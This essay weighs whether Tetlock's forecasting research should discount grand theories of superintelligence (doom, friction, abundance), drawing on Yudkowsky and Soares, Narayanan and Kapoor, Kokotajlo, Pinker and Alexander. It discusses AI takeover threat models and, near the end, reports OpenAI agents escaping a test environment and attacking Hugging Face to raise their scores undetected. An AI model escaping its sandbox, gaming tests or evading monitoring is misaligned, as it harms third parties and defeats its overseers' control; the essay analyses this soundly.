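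Scoring causal forecasts is harder, because history happens only once. The institute's solution is to use Freeciv, a free version of the empire-building strategy game *Civilization*. A researcher can replay a saved game as often as needed, with and without a change to one decision, to see the full range of results. Someone could replay a simulated Borodino a thousand times to measure how much Napoleon's order affected the outcome. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, so the method assumes only that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions is similar in both, which nobody has shown.

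Making good policy does not always require seeing far ahead. Gardner and Tetlock recommended building things to withstand surprises and trying changes on a small scale, "one cautious step at a time". New Zealand had no warning of the earthquake that struck Christchurch in 2011, but most of the country's buildings could withstand an earthquake, and fewer than 200 people died. A somewhat larger earthquake in Haiti the year before killed hundreds of thousands. A government that adjusts its policies as results come in needs to know what its next step will do, but it needs to know much less about conditions in twenty years. This approach works best when mistakes are reversible and their effects show quickly.

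Power can also reduce uncertainty. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A jailer can predict a prisoner's whereabouts very accurately without understanding him, because the jailer controls where he can go. Once that control ends, so does the accuracy.

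## Whether the evidence counts against grand theories of superintelligence

Some writers expect a superintelligence to control all of humanity as a jailer controls prisoners, with the power over events that Tolstoy said Napoleon lacked. Others expect events to frustrate a superintelligence as they frustrated Napoleon, and a third group expects it to end disease and poverty. The belief that one principle guarantees any of these outcomes is a grand theory. Tetlock found that hedgehogs forecast badly, which seems to be a quick reason to dismiss all such theories, since they sound like hedgehogs' ideas.

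### One theory of doom and two of hope

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and Nate Soares, its president. In 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes them as saying of the title's claim, "We do not mean that as hyperbole".

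Their argument has three main steps. Developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals with present methods, so a superintelligence would probably want things that nobody intended. People would then be an obstacle to it, or would be using land and energy that it wanted. And it would be clever enough to defeat them. The third step is the one about power over history. The argument gives no date and applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, but its supporters do not think that condition far-fetched. MIRI's *The Problem*, a short statement of the case, points out that leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do.

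Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict how a conflict with a superintelligence would end without knowing how it would unfold. Their book separates "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls", a distinction Quirk praises in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody can foresee which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but anyone can foresee that you will almost certainly lose. Tolstoy also believed that countless unknowable details add up to a fixed result, but he concluded that nobody could predict it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think some such results are easy to predict.

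Some predictions are easy, but we can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know the odds. Chess is a closer comparison. A beginner who plays a strong program can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing, because such programs have beaten players like him countless times. We have no such record of contests between people and a superintelligence. Chess also gives both sides equal pieces, whereas people would start with the power stations, factories and armies. Whether the outcome is easy to predict depends on how much a great advantage in thinking can make up for a bad starting position, which the theory's critics dispute.

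Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their few smartest AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". His scenario does not require extinction, and what happens to people depends on what those minds value.

The most developed theory of friction comes from the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI affects the world through a long causal chain. A company has to turn a new model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although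 everyone can see the harm from the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits are outside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, expect it to have profound effects, and decline to say what will follow the decades they describe. Their argument is therefore narrower than a grand theory in which friction and chance always defeat cleverness. But they think human forecasters already predict politics nearly as well as its irreducible uncertainty allows, and they reject the idea of a superintelligence that could overcome every barrier.

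The other hopeful theory is that abundance follows from intelligence. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Farrell and Shalizi (2026) quote the line with disapproval in *AI as Social Technology*. They think such writers expect AI to remove the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, makes a more careful case. It suggests that the pessimists' argument becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". An AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against all such viruses.

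The substitution shows how much the theories of doom and abundance share. Both depend on intelligence bringing enormous power, but they differ about what the power is for. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* notes that boosters and doomers alike proclaim the technology's "awesome power". One person can hold both views. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post covered by Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that AI could become the greatest source of progress in nearly every field, and also that people could lose control of it.

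### The argument for discounting all three

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that there are many ideological types of hedgehog, including "an environmental doomster hedgehog" who thinks we are on the edge of apocalypse, and "a boomster hedgehog". He wasn't speaking of superintelligence, but it is easy to extend his list. The argument would then run:

1. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs.
2. The theories of doom, friction and abundance are hedgehog theories.
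3. Tetlock's result carries over to forecasts about superintelligence.
4. So we should discount all three theories.

The first premise, that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, is true of the experts Tetlock studied, though the difference was much smaller among later tournament volunteers. But even a large difference would support only a weaker conclusion.

Tetlock's findings give a reader a reason to ignore a hedgehog's confidence in a theory, but hardly any reason to believe the opposite of what he says. Suppose she gives a theory a 10% chance before she hears that a famous hedgehog is certain of it. If hedgehogs become certain of false theories as readily as of true ones, she should stay at 10%. She should go lower only if they become certain of false theories more readily, which Tetlock did not find. His hedgehogs were wrong more often than right when they were boldest, but a bold forecast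 that comes true 40% of the time still does better than a random choice among three outcomes.

### Whether a theory can be a hedgehog

Tetlock's questionnaire measured traits of people, such as their need for closure, and the same theory can attract people who reason in very different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Scott Alexander, who accepts much of their reasoning, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, according to IT之家's news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. In a large survey cited in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%, and the average answer was 15–20%. Someone who puts 10% on a frightening theory and the rest on other possibilities is treating it as a fox would.

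A theory can rest on one idea and still be true. Newton explained the tides and the motions of the planets with a single law of gravity, and astronomers used it to make very accurate forecasts. Tetlock's result suggests that such theories have not worked well for forecasting politics so far, but it doesn't show that an event involving politics can never have one dominant cause.

The second premise has some support. Tetlock's questionnaire gave fox points for thinking politics unpredictable, so the content of a person's beliefs already affected the score slightly. People who dislike ambiguity may also be drawn to theories that leave no room for argument. The way to test this is to look at how a theory's supporters behave when events go against them, as Tetlock did with his experts.

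By that test, the people in the current dispute look mixed. Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of the two Normal Technology writers that his 2021 forecasts about AI's social effects were mostly wrong in direction. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become. The Normal Technology writers, Narayanan and Kapoor, say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Their position is consistent, because a better model is no surprise if institutions set the pace of change, though it sounds like a hedgehog's immunity to evidence.

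They are also sceptical about combining their view with the rival one in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and others imagined AI systems that improve themselves and soon escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two works rest on different accounts of cause and effect, so anyone who mixes them risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

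This objection is stronger against mixing two explanations into one story than against mixing probabilities, where it is weak. A fox who finds both theories believable can settle on a probability between theirs, even though neither theory supports that number. Her forecast expresses doubt about which theory is right and need not describe a world halfway between them. Acting on that forecast is harder, since a plan for half a transformation might suit neither future. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest looking for policies that both camps can support, and they have been working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team.

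### How far Tetlock's result carries

The best evidence for the third premise is that Tetlock's good forecasters did well outside their own fields, and that his hedgehogs did badly whatever their ideology. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions about their own specialties. An AI researcher who confidently describes the world of 2040 fits that pattern closely.

Most of Tetlock's questions, however, covered five years or less, and those in the later tournaments covered months. The status quo usually holds over such periods. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. If he is right, the fox's habit of predicting small changes becomes less reliable as forecasts reach further ahead. A fox who knew this could adjust for it, but foxes earned their good scores mainly on short-term forecasts.

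Unprecedented events raise a different difficulty, because base rates can be a poor guide to them. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and his colleagues recall a 3 March 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen about the new coronavirus. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the exponential spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought the world hard to model and very bad scenarios unlikely. He cited Tetlock's work in support of the base-raters. If cases double every four days, they multiply by about 180 in a month, so anyone who waited for large numbers at home before believing the extrapolation would have very little time left to respond.

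The base-raters lost that argument, though an example picked afterwards proves little about which camp is usually right. Alexander and his colleagues mention a case where the base-raters were right, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. They reply that they ask only for the best available judgement under uncertainty. They object to people who are very unsure whether something is dangerous and then act as if they were sure it was safe.

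Past predictions of apocalypse are the most popular base rate for AI doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation and global warming, each of which many people expected to destroy civilisation, though none has. The writer suspects that a common social pattern, which appeared only with modern technology, lies behind these fears, but grants that the reasoning for each prediction needs separate evaluation.

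The list settles little, as an old rule of Laplace's shows. If something has happened s times in n trials, and we knew nothing beforehand, the rule gives it a chance of (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) next time. After four failed predictions, the fifth has a 1 ÷ 6 chance of coming true, or about 17%. After fifty, the chance would be about 2%. The result depends on how many scares the compiler counts and on the rule's assumption that we knew nothing at the start. Two of the four, nuclear war and global warming, are also dangers that people have worked to reduce and that still exist. And the list could not include a correct prediction, because nobody would be left to compile it if civilisation had ended.

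The theories are even harder to score because they are conditional. If nobody builds a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim will never be tested. If someone does and they are right, nobody will survive to score it. Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, has called this kind of doom unfalsifiable. The charge is partly fair, since the book gives no timetable that could be proved wrong. But it also applies to the friction theory. Its proponents say that the world of 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but they decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and a prescription can't be scored.

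The same difficulty appears in a much shorter theory that Tetlock discussed. In the Wharton interview, he quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever dominates artificial intelligence this century will dominate the world, and called it a prediction "that we can monitor". As it stands, the remark fails Tetlock's clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would have to ask what it means to dominate AI, what it means to dominate the world, and whether dominating the world has to come after dominating AI.

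### What people mean by the outside view

Much of the case for discounting grand theories is presented as taking the "outside view". The phrase first meant predicting a project's course from the statistics of similar projects, while ignoring the details an "inside view" would examine. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that people now use the phrase for many other things, which gain a good reputation they haven't earned. Kokotajlo had once urged colleagues to use the outside view far more, but by 2021 he thought that only about a fifth of the phrase's uses involved a class of similar cases at all.

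Kokotajlo's list of the other uses of "outside view" includes extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and "foxy aggregation", which means making several estimates by different methods and averaging them with intuitive weights. He accepts any of these methods where it suits the problem. He objects that forecasting tournaments did not test them all, and that a listener can't tell which one a person used when she says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely". Sometimes, when he asked, the person had relied only on what he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic, the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction.

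In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, would not rule out that AI could wipe out humanity. He ranked it with the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow, and called it "a made-up risk" that people believe in because of films. Films may well explain why the idea is familiar, but that has no bearing on whether it is true. The comparison with aliens is convincing only to someone who already thinks the probability is tiny. Unlike an alien landing, very capable AI is something companies are trying to bring about.

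Some readers objected to the criticism, though they otherwise liked it. One reviewer wrote that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his forecasts, and that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism" but nobody gives those up. Another kept "inside view" and "outside view" to mark a real difference between reasoning from mechanisms and reasoning from patterns. Kokotajlo stood by the stronger version, but the milder advice, to ask what a person means by the phrase, is enough to deal with the argument from Tetlock. Someone who says that foxes would reject the theory of doom may be citing a class of similar cases, an average of expert opinions, or a feeling that the theory is strange, and the first two deserve more weight than the third.

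Someone argued that because nobody had ever seen AI take off, forecasters must use the outside view. Kokotajlo answered that this was exactly backwards. The method would work well with a long record of such events, but without one a forecaster has to choose the comparison, and the forecast depends mostly on that choice. Superintelligence might resemble earlier inventions, earlier panics, or the arrival of a more capable species, and each suggests a different probability.

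The structure of the pessimists' argument is a better reason to doubt their certainty. In a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who fear AI reason abstractly from "one dubious assumption after another". A reviewer at Lawfare names three questions that he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If a reader gives the pessimistic answer to each question a 70% chance, assuming the pessimistic answers to the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 34%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the reader would need to average more than 98% across the three.

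This doesn't refute the theory, and a 34% chance would still be alarming. But it explains how someone can find each step likely and still be far from certain of the conclusion. The pessimists can answer that many separate routes lead to disaster, so blocking one leaves the others. That raises the chance of the second step much more than that of the first, on which all the routes depend.

### Friction as a grand theory

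The claim that "no mind can steer history" covers every possible mind for the whole of the future, so it is at least as sweeping as the theory of doom. A reader who discounts only the frightening hedgehogs applies Tetlock's result unevenly. Suppose she gives 40% to doom, 40% to friction, 10% to abundance and 10% to something nobody has thought of. If she halves her confidence in each of the three theories, she gets 20%, 20%, 5% and 55%. Doom is still as likely as friction, so her lower confidence in the theories need not reassure her.

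Pinker made one argument for friction in the autumn of 2026, in an open letter he wrote after declining Alexander's challenge to a public debate. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolating it from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

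Alexander answers the first half of this with evidence that intelligence behaves like a quantity. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last at almost everything, including skills that nobody specifically trained. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He also cites a spoof paper. "On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines" argues that no machine can be bigger than a person, since a snake is longer than a man but thinner. Size is ambiguous in close cases, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way.

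He has the stronger case on intelligence. But all those scores come from tests a system takes by itself, and none measures influence over people who are free to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor had already separated intelligence from power in their original essay, which the AI Futures Project quotes. They wrote that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that humanity has gained it mainly through technology.

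The second half of Pinker's argument is harder to answer. A mind could not work out what a new drug does to the liver over ten years by thought alone, unless someone had already collected the facts it needed. According to a reader's comment at Understanding AI, Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a superintelligence with a webcam would arrive at general relativity as a hypothesis. The AI Futures Project makes the more modest reply that how much experience a mind needs depends on the mind, since self-driving cars have taken over two decades to develop but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. A better learner would need fewer trials, though it might still have to wait for those that are inherently slow.

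People's difficulty in forecasting is weaker evidence for friction than it first appears. The same comment at Understanding AI describes fusion reactors, which hold a gas so hot and chaotic that it would escape in milliseconds if left alone. Fairly simple control systems contain it by measuring and correcting it very fast, without needing to predict what it would do in an hour. A ruler who could watch every street and respond within minutes might similarly keep control of a country without predicting its politics any better than Tetlock's experts did.

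The example undermines the inference that nobody can control what nobody can predict. But the controller owes its success more to its speed, the instruments all around the gas and the magnets strong enough to hold it than to cleverness. A superintelligence would first have to acquire equivalent means of observing and influencing human society, and the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe would hinder this. According to a Carnegie Endowment interview summary, Kapoor thinks even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield power in the world.

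The barriers may not hold if the system can influence the people who maintain them. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to influence officials and cut red tape. It also thinks that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that the most cautious have little effect on it. One study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without asking their hospitals, at a time when hospitals had barely adopted AI tools for detecting sepsis. This shows that people will bypass an institution to get something useful, but not that they would hand over command of an army. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot also still makes the decision herself.

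The theory of abundance faces the same barriers as the theory of doom, and more. A universal vaccine needs trials, factories, and billions of people willing to take it, whereas someone who released a virus would not need their consent. If the need for cooperation slows change, it is more certain to slow the benefits than the harms. Abundance also depends on the power of superintelligence being used as people would wish, which intelligence alone does not guarantee.

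### The record of forecasts about AI

Events have begun to test some of these writers, though mostly on how fast the technology would advance. The table includes the clearest cases.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, novelist and mathematician, 1993 | Machines of superhuman intelligence, able to improve themselves, within thirty years | The thirty years passed without one |
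| Steven Pinker, 2022 | Larger models would not overcome failures such as being unable to add two trophies and one | GPT-4 could do it, and later models solved far harder problems |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | The course of AI technology up to 2026 | Largely right |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI's effects on society up to 2026 | Mostly wrong in direction |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025 | AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitics | The best systems were about level with them |

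De Neufville notes in Telling the Future that the deadline for Vinge's prediction was only a few years ago. The account of Pinker's guesses comes from Alexander, who was arguing against Pinker and had reason to choose his worst guesses, but Pinker's own admission supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a rival theory to Kokotajlo's but still call his technical predictions "eerily accurate".

Recent errors in forecasting AI have mostly been underestimates. Forecasters with good general records have also put its progress too low year after year, as Alexander showed in his history of their misses. Kokotajlo, who had a definite theory of where the technology was going, did better than people who started from the ordinary pace of change. This favours hedgehogs on this one subject, but a few famous forecasts are a poor sample, and the sample should also include people who expected superintelligence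 too early, like Vinge.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained teams, and a draw is consistent with that, so their forecast has not yet failed. But according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, events have already falsified their predictions on forecasting and persuasion or soon will. Alexander and his colleagues pointed out that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit of human foresight at the level of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at that of single superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant the limit to be a fixed number, since better polls and tools lower the irreducible error for everyone. This answer is reasonable, but it makes their forecast harder to disprove. If people with AI tools keep pace with the AI, Narayanan and Kapoor can call it a draw at any level of accuracy.

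How fast AI improves affects one part of the pessimists' argument, the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence soon. Suppose a reader put that chance at 30% and, after seeing the record, raises it to 60%. If she thinks a superintelligence would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity, her estimate of the overall risk doubles from 6% to 12%. She keeps the 20% the same because forecasts about test scores are not evidence of what a superintelligence could do to a country that resisted it.

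Kokotajlo's record bears a little more directly on that question, because he foresaw how the machines would develop but misjudged what people would do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that hardly anyone expected so many people to take up AI companions, and that the election manipulation many had predicted did not happen. They conclude that the social effects of a technology do not follow from its technical logic. This is evidence about human foresight in a period when the machines were weak. A superintelligence might be as surprised by society as Kokotajlo was, or it might understand people better than he did, and we can't tell which from his errors.

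More direct evidence comes from what AI systems do against resistance. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to raise their test scores. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* notes that OpenAI did not find out until Hugging Face told it. The agents coordinated in ways OpenAI had not anticipated and got past barriers it trusted, but they did not get control of anything that people could not take back.

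Each side can find support in this. The friction theorists relied on monitoring, which failed here. The pessimists' theory depends on a system keeping what it seizes, but these agents were trying to get a better score on a test. De Neufville, who accepts neither theory, said he did not know whether a singularity was approaching, and he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years below 10%. He still called it "a dangerous moment in human history", because a more capable swarm might have broken into the banking system.

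Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform a field of work. They say that reaching such thresholds will test their thesis about barriers outside the technology much more severely. Their case will be stronger if a field still changes slowly after agents reach its threshold, and Kokotajlo's will be stronger if the field changes within months while the people in charge are trying to slow it down.
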